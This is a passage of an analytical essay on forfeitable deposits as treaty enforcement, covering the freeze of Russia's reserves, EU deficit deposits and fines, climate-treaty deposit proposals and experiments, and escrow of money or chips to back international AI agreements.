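The freeze on Russia's reserves shows what can happen to assets a government holds in another jurisdiction. The invasion isn't good evidence about whether a declared penalty of €300 billion would have deterred Russia, because the reserves weren't a treaty deposit. Russia had not agreed to forfeit them if it invaded a neighbour, and no tribunal ruled on the freeze before it took effect.

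The EU has frozen the principal without confiscating it. Its defenders can argue that this is a lawful response to a grave breach of international law, and that Russia could still recover the money if the EU lifted the freeze. But the EU has changed the terms while holding the money. EU governments renewed the freeze every six months until December 2025, when they made it open-ended. Since 2024, they have also taken most of the profit from investing the cash and used it for Ukraine. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) put Euroclear's income from the assets at €3.6 billion so far that year, 6 per cent less than in the same period of 2025.

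In July 2026 the EU amended its sanctions rules again, allowing European courts to forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. Russia's central bank, which had sued Euroclear in Moscow for €200 billion, believes the EU made the change to protect the company. In November the bank's lawyers asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to seize documents from Euroclear's headquarters. They described the amendment as "tailor-made", according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). The alleged collusion is unproven, but another government considering a deposit would notice that the EU could change the law during a dispute over assets in its own territory.

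Euroclear is worried too. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) reported its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, as saying that Russian funds made up more than 80 per cent of its balance sheet and that no amount of capital would let it survive a unilateral confiscation. Euroclear could lose the assets and still face claims for their value in courts outside Europe. Urbain added that Belgian taxpayers might have to share the cost, because the Belgian state is a shareholder in Euroclear. She also said that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law. She has an obvious interest in preventing confiscation, but a depository also depends on its customers' trust.

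A small fear of the custodian can prevent a deposit altogether. Let c be the yearly chance that the custodian's government takes the deposit over an unrelated quarrel, whether or not the depositor has kept the agreement. For an irreversible gain, the deposit has to be at least

G / ((1 − c)(p − f)),

while an honest state will post no more than

V / (r + c + (1 − c)f).

The table uses the earlier example, in which cheating gains $10 billion, a cheat has a 90 per cent chance of forfeiting the deposit and an honest party has a 1 per cent chance. It also assumes the agreement is worth $500 million a year to the depositor and that locking up the money costs 2 per cent a year in lost return.

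| Yearly chance of an unrelated seizure | Smallest deposit that deters | Largest deposit an honest state will post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11.2 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 1% | $11.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2% | $11.5 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 5% | $11.8 billion | $6.3 billion |

At a 2 per cent risk, no deposit is both large enough to deter cheating and small enough for an honest state to accept. The risk hardly weakens the deterrent, but it leads the honest state to refuse to take part. The calculation treats a seizure as a total loss, so a freeze that eventually ended would do less damage. The same calculation applies to chips placed abroad if the host government could seize them.

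The security account reduced this risk by putting Iran's money in a third country, in the name of a fourth country's central bank, under rules that neither Iran nor the United States could change alone. Keeping money in a third country is not always enough. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let about $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, where it could be spent only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. The following month Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. American officials then told members of Congress that they had agreed with Qatar not to let Iran use the money for the time being, although Iran had already released the prisoners.

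## Deposits for excessive deficits in the euro area

In 1997 the governments preparing to share the euro wrote a forfeitable deposit into European Union law. They were better placed than Iran and the United States had been when setting up the security account, because they were allies with a common court to settle disputes and a common budget they already paid into. But no government has lodged a deposit under these rules.

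The rules exist because countries that share a currency suffer from each other's debts. If one government borrows more than it can repay, the others may have to choose between rescuing it and risking a banking crisis. The EU therefore expects each member to keep its annual deficit, the amount by which government spending exceeds revenue, at or below 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the country's yearly output. A government facing an election may prefer to exceed the limit. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 threatened to penalise euro members that exceeded it.

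### What a government would have had to deposit

The original deposit earned no interest and had two parts, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*. One was fixed at 0.2 per cent of GDP, and the other was a tenth of the excess over the limit. If d is the deficit as a percentage of GDP, the first deposit, also as a percentage of GDP, was

0.2 + (d − 3) / 10,

up to a maximum of 0.5. Hansard's *HL Deb 09 December 1997 vol 584 cc7-8WA* (1997) records the British government's estimate that this maximum would be about £3.7 billion for the United Kingdom if it joined the euro.

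A government whose deficit stayed too high had to add the variable part again each year. After two years the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments vote, would normally turn the deposit into a fine. Euro members without excessive deficits would share the money.

In 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, the EU moved the deposits to earlier stages. A government that strayed too far from its agreed budget plans could have to lodge an interest-bearing deposit of 0.2 per cent of GDP. If the Council then found its deficit excessive, the interest stopped. If the government still took no effective action, the deposit became a fine. If it continued to refuse, it could be fined up to a further 0.5 per cent of GDP. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2010)524* shows that a government that had not lodged an interest-bearing deposit could still have to lodge one without interest,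 but only for "particularly serious non-compliance".

The table converts these percentages into euros under each set of rules, using Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, as the example. Bulgaria's GDP is about €115 billion, and its deficit for 2026 is likely to be about 5 per cent of GDP.

| Rules | Payment | Share of GDP | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | First deposit, without interest | 0.4% | €460 million |
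| 2011 | Deposit with interest | 0.2% | €230 million |
| 2011 | Deposit without interest | 0.2% | The same €230 million |
| 2011 | Fine for taking no effective action | 0.2% | The same €230 million |
| 2011 | Fine at the last stage | 0.4% | €460 million |
| 2026 | Fine for taking no effective action | up to 0.02% every six months | €23 million |
| 2026 | Fine at the last stage | up to 0.05% every six months | €58 million |

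A deficit of 5 per cent lets Bulgaria spend €2.3 billion a year more than the limit allows. The government has to repay what it borrows, but ministers gain the chance to put off unpopular cuts or tax rises, and they keep that benefit even if the Council later penalises the country.

All these deposits fell due only after the Council had found fault with a government, so a euro member kept its money until its fellow members voted to ask for it. An Ethereum validator must deposit its money in advance, as Iran did with its first billion.

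### Who measures, who proposes and who votes

National statisticians report each government's deficit twice a year, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks the figures. The two figures can differ enough to matter. Bulgaria reported a deficit of 3.1 per cent for 2025, while Eurostat's figure was 3.5 per cent, according to The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026). Eurostat's staff are paid whether or not they find errors, so the verifier's dilemma hardly arises.

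The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses these figures and its own forecasts to recommend each step to the Council. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), as amended in 2024, sets out the sequence:

1. The Council decides that a deficit is excessive, sets limits on spending and gives the government up to six months to act.
2. If the Council finds that the government has taken no effective action, it has two months to order a euro member to take further measures.
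3. If the government ignores that order too, the Council has four months to impose the last-stage fine.

The 2011 law added earlier penalties to the first two decisions.

Only euro members vote on a euro member's case, and the accused member has no vote. A decision normally needs a qualified majority, which is 55 per cent of the voting states with at least 65 per cent of their combined population. Germany and France have more than 40 per cent of the euro area's people, so they can block a decision with any third state.

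The 2011 law reversed this rule for the deposits and early fines, which took effect unless a qualified majority rejected the Commission's recommendation within ten days. Under today's voting weights, Germany, France and a third state could keep a penalty in force even if every other state opposed it.

But the Commission still had to recommend a penalty, just as someone has to post an assertion on an optimistic rollup, and it could decline to do so. Even after the change, an ordinary majority still decided whether a deficit was excessive and whether a government had acted on it. In a separate treaty of 2012, euro members promised to support the Commission on those questions unless a qualified majority of them disagreed, but they set no penalty for breaking that promise.

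### France and Germany in 2003, Spain and Portugal in 2016

Germany had pressed hardest for the pact, but by 2003 both Germany and France had run deficits above 3 per cent for two years. The Commission asked the Council to find that neither had done enough and to order further measures, the last step before deposits. On 25 November the proposals failed to win a qualified majority. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. Ministers put both procedures on hold and accepted promises of later cuts.

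The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court ruled that ministers could not suspend the procedure using a method of their own. It also declined to treat the Council's failure to reach a majority as a decision it could overturn. The Commission won on the main point, but France and Germany still lodged no deposits, and in 2005 governments loosened the pact.

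In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action. The 2011 rules set the fine at 0.2 per cent of GDP, about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, but allowed the Commission to recommend less if a government gave good reasons. Both governments pointed to their reforms and to the difficult state of their economies, and the Commission recommended a fine of zero. Reverse voting, which was meant to make penalties harder to block, made this recommendation harder to overturn because only a qualified majority of the Council could reject it.

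According to Parltrack, the 2011 law also allows a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP on a government that misrepresents its deficit or debt figures, deliberately or through serious negligence. In 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.9 million because officials in the region of Valencia had left health spending out of the accounts. It fined Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over figures from the region of Salzburg.

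Spain's fine was less than 1 per cent of the maximum, and ministers may have found such a small sum easier to impose. The proof was also firmer, because investigators could compare the original figures with the corrected ones and trace who had left the bills out. By contrast, deciding whether a government has taken "effective action" on its deficit requires a judgement about its whole budget. Spain challenged its fine in court and lost.

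### Smaller fines and the case against Bulgaria

A Commission review in 2020 found that both the Commission and the Council had been reluctant to penalise governments over their deficits. Reverse voting had given the Commission more influence, but it had not used this to propose penalties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) recounts this history and the Commission's decision in 2022 to make the fines smaller so that the EU would be more willing to use them.

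The 2024 reform cut the last-stage fine from as much as 0.5 per cent of GDP to at most 0.05 per cent every six months. The money goes into the EU budget, and a government that later corrects its deficit gets no refund. The reform abolished the procedure that triggered the interest-bearing deposit but left unchanged the separate law that contained both deposits. In October 2025, the Commission proposed deleting both. The European Parliament approved the amended law a year later by 450 votes to 135, according to Votemap's *Anpassning av äldre förordningar om EU:s ekonomiska styrning till reformen från 2024*.

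The EU's main treaty still allows the Council to demand an interest-free deposit from a euro member that keeps ignoring its orders. The 2024 rules let the Council require this deposit on top of a last-stage fine, but they no longer specify how large it should be or when the government would forfeit it.

On 24 November 2026 the Commission recommended a finding that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action. Only Bulgaria faces a fine, because Hungary doesn't use the euro. The Sofia Globe's *Dombrovskis* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, as putting the fine at up to 0.02 per cent of GDP. BlackSeaNews' *ЄС може накласти штраф до 23 млн євро на Болгарію* puts it at up to €23 million. The EU had never fined a member over its deficit, as The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) noted on the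 day of the announcement. The recommendation still needed the Council's approval.

According to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026), Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, objected that other countries in the same procedure were failing to reduce their deficits. Ten procedures were open at the time. The Commission put eight of them on hold, those for Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia, according to ACTMedia's *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case* (2026).

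Radev has a point about deficits. The Commission expects Belgium and France to have deficits of 5.7 per cent in 2028 if their policies don't change. But compliance with the new rules depends mainly on how fast a government's spending grows. Belgium's spending was due to grow by 2.2 per cent in 2026, below its ceiling of 2.5 per cent. Its planned growth of 3.1 per cent in 2027 was too high, but an exemption for military spending covered the excess. Federalna's *Evropska komisija upozorila 11 članica EU-a zbog prekoračenja budžetskih pravila* (2026) reports that 19 of the 27 members use this exemption. The Commission can defend treating Bulgaria differently under these rules, but the exemptions make it harder for an outsider to tell leniency from a correct ruling.

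### Why no government has paid

The usual explanation is that ministers go easy on each other because they expect to face the same procedure themselves. The votes of 2003 fit this well. Under the 1997 rules, governments with sound budgets would have received a share of any fine, but that wasn't enough to produce a majority. Ministers from the 20 other euro members would decide Bulgaria's case. Six of those members have open procedures, and they have about 45 per cent of the 20 countries' population, enough to block the finding. Many of the others have reason to be careful too. The Commission judged only eight of 17 euro-area draft budgets for 2027 compliant, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026).

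*Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact* (2016), a statistical study by the political scientists Baerg and Hallerberg, compared the Commission's assessments of national budget plans with the opinions the Council adopted. It found that populous states, and states whose voters were hostile to the EU, were better able to weaken the Commission's criticism.

The Commission did not have to fear being fined next, but it had other reasons to hold back from fining governments. It depends on them to carry out EU law, and a large fine could turn voters against the EU without reducing the deficit. A fine also adds to the deficit. A fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP would raise a deficit of 5 per cent to 5.2 per cent. A deposit is milder, because in the national accounts the government still owns the money and loses only the interest. At 3 per cent interest, Bulgaria would lose about €14 million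 a year on a deposit of €460 million.

The Commission's remedy is a smaller fine that is more likely to be imposed. If governments had expected a one-in-ten chance of paying the old €230 million fine, a certain fine of €23 million would deter them equally well. The Commission proposed its first such fine within two months of Parliament's vote, which suggests that size had been an obstacle. But this is only one case, and Bulgaria is a small country with few votes. The new fine is also cheap for a government that wants to overspend. Two payments a year would total €46 million, or 2 per cent of the €2.3 billion by which Bulgaria exceeds the limit.

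Defenders of the pact argue that the threat of fines changed budgets even though nobody paid one. In *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), Caselli and Wingender found more deficits close to the limit, and fewer very large ones, than they would have expected without it. In *Fiscal discipline in EMU?* (2020), de Jong and Gilbert found that governments planned larger budget cuts when the Council recommended larger ones. Neither result isolates the effect of the fines, because a government under scrutiny also worries about its reputation and what lenders will charge it. Some of the improvement was also only in the reported figures. In 2006 von Hagen and Wolff found that governments had used accounting devices to hold down their reported deficits after the pact took effect.

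The EU has been more willing to threaten money it already holds. In March 2012 the Council voted to suspend €495 million of development funds due to Hungary the following year. Hungary tightened its budget, and in June the Council lifted the suspension before it took effect. A finding against Bulgaria would oblige the Commission to propose suspending some of the country's EU funds, though The Sofia Globe's *Proposal to fine Bulgaria has no connection to introduction of the euro* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that this would not happen automatically. Suspended funds are closer to a working deposit than anything in the pact, since the EU can keep the money without collecting it. They give the EU much less leverage over a rich member that pays in more than it receives.

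## Deposits in climate treaties: proposals and laboratory tests

Euro members never had to lodge a deposit because other governments first had to vote to demand one. Researchers who study climate treaties have proposed collecting the deposit when a state joins. No climate treaty has adopted the idea, so the evidence for it comes from models and laboratory games played for small sums.

### Kyoto's penalties and Canada's exit

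The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required 36 industrialised countries to bring their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of 5.2 per cent below the 1990 level. Each country received permits for the emissions its target allowed and could trade them with the others. A country that emitted more than its permits covered would have to make up the excess plus 30 per cent of it in the next period, and could not sell permits in the meantime.

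Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, explain why neither penalty had much force. The extra cuts required the offender to punish itself. They weren't legally binding, nothing further happened to a country that ignored them, and a country could escape them by leaving the treaty. The ban on selling permits had almost no effect on an offender, because a country short of permits has none to sell.

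Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, a year before the first period ended. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said Kyoto would cost taxpayers 14 billion Canadian dollars in payments to other countries, or $1,600 per family, "with no impact on emissions or the environment". Leaving cost Canada little or nothing. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take part in the second period, and the United States had never ratified the treaty.

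The countries that stayed eventually met their first targets, some by buying permits. But this is weak evidence that the penalties worked, because the targets were easy to meet. The financial crisis had reduced emissions, and the collapse of communist-era industry had left Russia and Ukraine with large surpluses of permits. Also, 27 of the 36 countries belonged to the EU, which had much stronger ways to make them comply.

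### A deposit as large as the cost of compliance

Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012), in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*, proposed replacing these penalties with a deposit. Amundsen, Lie and colleagues (2014), in *Effective climate agreement not likely*, describe a version with an international secretariat as the holder:

1. On ratifying the treaty, each state deposits a significant sum with the secretariat.
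2. It adds to the deposit every year until the period covered by the targets begins.
3. At the end of that period, a state that has met its target gets the whole deposit back with interest.
4. A state that has missed its target loses part or all of the deposit.

By the end of step 2, the deposit should be at least as large as the cost of meeting the target. The treaty can also require a state to forfeit its deposit if it withdraws. On Kent's figures, a Canadian deposit of more than $14 billion would have made staying cheaper than leaving. It would also have bound the Conservatives, who were in power by 2011, to the Kyoto commitment that the Liberals had ratified in 2002.

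A state that stops paying in can lose what it has already deposited. Iran's security account had no such rule, so Iran could let the balance fall below the agreed minimum without losing the money still in the account.

The deposit a treaty needs depends on how much a state forfeits for a partial failure. Suppose a state has to cut 500 million tonnes of emissions, and the cost rises steadily from nothing for the first tonne to $100 for the last. The whole cut costs $25 billion. If missing the target by any amount forfeits a $25 billion deposit, the state does best to comply. But if it forfeits the deposit in proportion to the shortfall, each missing tonne costs it only $50. It would make the cheaper half of the cuts and skip the rest, saving $18.75 billion and forfeiting $12.5 billion. A proportional penalty would need a deposit of $50 billion, or $100 for every tonne. The all-or-nothing rule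 needs a smaller deposit, but a state that narrowly missed its target because of a cold winter would lose all of it.

Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre consider the threat of forfeiture credible because the other members would benefit from confiscating the money. The euro area's experience is a reason to doubt this, since governments there would have shared the fines and still didn't vote for them.

Finding the money is another difficulty. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre thought that Norway could probably afford a large deposit but that southern European countries, then in a debt crisis, might not. A government short of cash could offer its own bonds instead, but these are only promises to pay, and a government that breaks the treaty might refuse to honour them.

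Paying in instalments throughout the agreement would reduce the cost. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) studies games that last a known number of rounds. Cooperation tends to unravel in these games because nobody can punish cheating in the last round, which gives players less reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. In the proposed scheme, players can pay a small deposit to a neutral intermediary after each round. They get the total back at the end if nobody has cheated, and a player who cheats loses its own deposits. Cheating early would lose a player little money but many rounds of cooperation, while cheating in the last round would lose it the full deposit.

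Suppose a state values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, and deposits earn no interest. Depositing $10 billion in the first year and getting it back in the tenth costs the state $3.7 billion in today's money. Depositing $1 billion a year for ten years costs $1.7 billion and still puts $10 billion at stake by the end. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that players will choose to make each payment, so long as the intermediary is certain to follow the refund rule. That certainty is hard to provide for states, as the freezing of Russia's reserves showed.

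### Why a deposit doesn't persuade states to join

*Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2013) starts with a simple model of a treaty backed by deposits, then adds imperfect monitoring, uncertainty, partial membership and reputation. A small example shows why it is harder to get countries to join such a treaty than to get members to comply.

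Ten identical countries can each spend $10 billion on cutting emissions. Each country's cuts are worth $3 billion to every one of the ten, including itself. If all ten act, each receives $30 billion of benefits for $10 billion, a net gain of $20 billion. But a country that secretly does nothing saves $10 billion and loses only the $3 billion its own cuts would have brought it, so it gains $7 billion by cheating.

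If cheating is always detected and honest countries never forfeit their deposits by mistake, any deposit above $7 billion makes compliance worthwhile. A deposit equal to the full $10 billion cost allows for imperfect monitoring. By the earlier formula for irreversible gains, it is large enough if a cheating country's chance of forfeiting it is at least 70 percentage points higher than an honest country's.

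A country that never joins can make the same $7 billion without risking a deposit, provided the others go ahead without it.

| Countries making cuts | Net gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −$1 billion | $9 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 5 | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| 9 | $17 billion | $27 billion |
| 10 | $20 billion | – |

Suppose the treaty takes effect once four countries have joined. A fifth would pay $10 billion for $3 billion of extra benefits, so it stays out. The ten countries together gain $80 billion instead of the $200 billion available. Even four members may be hard to find, because each would prefer to be one of the six outsiders. The deposit doesn't change this incentive, since a member that complies gets its money back. It may also deter states that are short of cash or unsure of meeting their targets.

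Enforcement costs increase the number of members a treaty needs to be worthwhile. If running the system cost each member $3 billion, a treaty with four members would lose them money, so it would need five. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) reports a similar result for treaties whose members pay for an independent enforcer. Such costs make fewer agreements worthwhile, but those that form have more members.

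One remedy is to make the agreement conditional on everyone joining. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a mechanism in which players pay deposits before deciding whether to contribute. If one player refuses to pay, the others get their deposits back and the agreement lapses. In the example, a country that refused would lose its $20 billion gain, so all ten would join.

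This works only if the other nine would really abandon the treaty. They could make $17 billion each by going ahead, and a country that expected this would stay out and collect $27 billion. For this reason, Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre doubt that states would believe a threat to cancel the whole agreement. They also expect that real differences between countries would make universal membership impractical, so they recommend combining deposits with other measures, such as trade restrictions against countries that stay out.

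### Deposits in the laboratory

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in a game where players could contribute to a shared benefit. Each player first decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who complied got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone who had paid got a refund, and the group played an ordinary voluntary contribution game.

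When the agreement needed every player, groups achieved nearly all the gains available from cooperation. Deposits were far less effective, and sometimes disrupted cooperation, when it needed only some of them (a majority, according to a later literature review). This may be because, as in the ten-country example, players who stay out can free-ride on those who commit. Some may also contribute less than they would have without any agreement, which could explain the disruption.

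Treaties usually need a minimum number of members to take effect. Kyoto needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. Once the United States had rejected it, Kyoto could not reach the second threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in return for the EU dropping its objections to Russian membership of the World Trade Organization. A high threshold can therefore let a reluctant state demand concessions. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015) let players vote on the threshold and found that this could be highly effective, but the players could not trade favours outside the game.

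*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports another experiment, in which players could free-ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining and then not contributing. Other players could pay to punish them. Punishing only the members who failed to contribute did not improve compliance. When players could also punish those who stayed out, compliance rose significantly, and players became more willing to pay for punishment.

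All this supports Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre's case for trade restrictions alongside deposits, but it doesn't show that a deposit must make cheating unprofitable. In Cherry and McEvoy's *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), players contributed more with deposits even when the benefits of cooperation were uncertain. Deposits too small to deter a selfish player also helped, apparently because they helped players coordinate. In the ten-country example, a country would still have $3 billion to gain by cheating after a $4 billion deposit. But seeing the other nine pay might make it more confident that they meant to act, and many people will contribute if they expect others to.

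Related experiments are less encouraging about small penalties. In games where groups voted whether to fine members who didn't contribute fully, two studies found that low fines had no significant effect, while a third found that they increased contributions. A small deposit may help a group whose members already want to cooperate, but there is little reason to rely on it to deter a state that wants to cheat.

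### Fines for missing a target you chose yourself

Under the Paris Agreement, which succeeded Kyoto, each state chooses its own emissions target and faces no financial penalty for missing it. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) tested whether automatic fines would improve this kind of agreement.

Players in groups of three each chose how much to produce, up to 40 units. They earned 12 points per unit, but a player hit by a disaster lost that round's earnings. The chance of disaster for each player was (Q/100)², where Q was the group's total production. A group earns the most on average if everyone produces about 19 units, which gives each player a 33 per cent chance of disaster. If each player cares only about their own earnings, they produce about 26 units each and face a 60 per cent chance.

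After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make pledges. Each player proposed a limit for their own production, the group voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to join. In some of these groups, members who exceeded their limits paid a fine of 8 points per extra unit, and all the members shared the fine equally. If all three players had joined, an offender got a third of the fine back, losing 5.33 points per unit. This equals what an extra unit is worth to a player when everyone is producing the best amount for the group.

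The fine was therefore just large enough to enforce a good agreement. Most players joined and most kept their pledges, but the pledges were too weak and production did not fall. Players could avoid the fine by promising little. Adding deposits to Paris targets would create the same temptation, because a state could protect its money by choosing an easier target. The scheme from Hovi, Greaker and colleagues needs targets that are already demanding when the deposits fall due.

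### What students can tell us about states

Del Ponte and colleagues recruited 371 people from a pool at the National University of Singapore, who earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars (about US$8) for half an hour online. Their choices may not show how governments would act with billions at stake.

The size of the sums may be a smaller problem than the laboratory setting, which removes most of the difficulties that make deposits between states fail. The computer records every contribution correctly, so cheats can't hide and honest players don't lose their deposits by mistake. Players have no reason to fear that the experimenter will seize their money in an unrelated quarrel. If one refusal is supposed to cancel the agreement, the software cancels it, and the remaining players can't negotiate another. A student decides alone, while a government answers to voters and industries, and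 its successor may disagree with it.

Successful experiments are weak evidence that deposits would work between states, because the laboratory provides perfect monitoring and a trusted referee. They show that people understand the incentives and respond to them when the rules are certain. Failures are more informative, because a scheme that breaks down under these conditions is unlikely to work without them. The failures also resemble the history of climate treaties. Players stayed out when others could go ahead without them, as the United States did with Kyoto, and they picked easy targets when they could set their own.

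### Why states that expect to fail refuse strict enforcement

Even a deposit that worked perfectly would need governments' agreement. States that expect to meet their targets have little to fear from strict enforcement and can gain from it, because other states will comply too, but those that expect to miss their targets have good reason to object. UN climate negotiations normally require consensus, so the most reluctant large emitters can block a strict system or insist on targets so weak that no state needs to worry about missing them.

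Aakre (2016), in *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, reviews how governments behaved in the Kyoto talks. The United States, Canada and the EU favoured a strong compliance system, apparently because they assumed it would be used against other countries. The United States didn't ratify the treaty, and Canada left before it could be penalised for excess emissions. Brazil, South Africa, India and China opposed the system until it became clear that it wouldn't apply to them. China also objected to outside interference on principle, and Hovi said in 2014 that China would not even accept international monitoring of its emissions.

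Strict enforcement therefore tends to attract states that already intend to comply. If only those states pay deposits, they all get their money back and emissions remain much the same as before.

Aakre proposes starting with a coalition of willing states. Before reluctant states join, its members would agree on demanding targets and on penalties for missing them. They would then use trade restrictions or rewards to bring the others in. The order matters because a state that has already joined can veto penalties it expects to suffer, while members can tax an outsider's exports without its consent.

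The studies that Aakre cites suggest that one country alone could not push China into comparable cuts, but that the industrialised countries together, including the United States, might bring in both China and India. Such a coalition would be hard to assemble. Aakre thought the United States might refuse to negotiate without China, and some EU governments regarded trade penalties against outsiders as illegitimate. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a treaty must enforce both membership and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He proposes separate, linked agreements for individual gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it best.

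Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre had already concluded that the gradual route would probably fail too. An effective coalition would need both China and the United States. For years each had refused to accept binding cuts until the other did, and China rejected any agreement negotiated outside the UN process.

The prospects for such a coalition have both worsened and improved since then. The United States, the largest economy that these researchers expected to support strict enforcement, left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026. But the EU has become more willing to impose costs on outsiders. Since the same month, companies importing steel, cement and some other goods into the EU have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them, less any carbon price paid abroad. The charge depends on carbon prices, not treaty membership, but a coalition could use a similar one to make staying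 out more expensive than posting a deposit.

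## Money or chips in escrow for an AI agreement

Few researchers have looked at deposits for agreements about AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) has the fullest discussion, but it concerns a promise not to attack rivals, whereas most proposed AI agreements would limit the training of more powerful systems. The two promises differ in how large a deposit they need, how easily anyone can prove a breach and whether a party that cheated could take its deposit back.

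### A promise not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, imagine that the United States develops AI that can outperform people at most or all intellectual work, well before any rival does. Other governments might fear that the United States would use this AI to design new weapons or cripple their defences. That would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the power to get its way in everything for as long as it liked. Patell and Guest think such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a government that thought it possible might go to war to prevent it, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange.

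The United States could reduce this danger by convincing rivals that it would never threaten their survival, even if it could. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint, but it doesn't limit what AI the United States builds.

Escrow gives a government something definite to lose. Expensive gestures of goodwill wouldn't convince anyone, because a government planning conquest would pay for them too. It has even more reason than a peaceful government to avoid a war before its AI is ready. Public promises are also weak, since a country that dominated the world would need a good reputation much less.

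In the paper's formal model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it, here the loss of the deposit, is at least as large as the gain from domination. With a penalty that large, peaceful and aggressive governments would both accept the arrangement, so rivals couldn't tell from a government's acceptance which kind it was.

One of the three difficulties Patell and Guest see with escrow is deciding when to return the deposit. If the United States knew the date, it could wait, collect its assets and then attack. The holder could instead keep the assets until some years after American AI reached an agreed milestone. That would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate, but would not protect them once the assets were returned.

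The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because AI could make a sum that is large today trivial. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a $200 billion deposit is about 0.7 per cent of annual output. If AI multiplied output tenfold, the same deposit would be less than 0.07 per cent. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A growing deposit depends on a state continuing to pay in, which Iran stopped doing. Artefacts would stay rare, but nobody can say what a government on the verge of dominating the world would give up for them.

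Theft remains a problem, because a country strong enough to crush its rivals could probably also take back its deposit by force. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States, for example, would then have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time to recover its deposit.

Patell and Guest describe these ideas as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. But if rivals doubt that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, or that it would misuse one, a deposit that only partly reassures them could be enough to stop them from starting a war.

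### How a limit on training differs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a more conventional treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit somewhat below what several well-known models of 2025 used.

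A state breaks this promise before it has the powerful AI, while its wealth and army are still ordinary, so the deposit is harder to steal back and more likely to matter to its owner. The gain from cheating may also be partly reversible, unlike a successful attack. If inspectors find a forbidden training run early enough, other states can insist that the offender stop it and delete the model. The gain becomes irreversible once the offender has hidden a copy or learned how to train another model.

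Violations of an AI agreement are much harder to prove, though, than most military attacks, which are obvious at least to the victim. A training run can take place in an unmarked building, and undeclared computation leaves no posted claim for a fraud proof to refute.

The return date also matters when a state withdraws. If a departing state got its deposit back at once, it could start training the next day without forfeiting anything. The holder therefore has to keep the deposit long enough for other states to respond, as Ethereum does with departing validators. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre. A deposit would have to stay locked for at least the notice period, and preferably for some time after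 it.

### How large a money deposit would be

Suppose a state could gain $100 billion from a forbidden training run and would keep the gain after detection. In any year, a cheat has a 50 per cent chance of forfeiting its deposit and an honest state has a 1 per cent chance. By the formula for irreversible gains, the deposit must be at least

$100 billion / (0.5 − 0.01) ≈ $204 billion.

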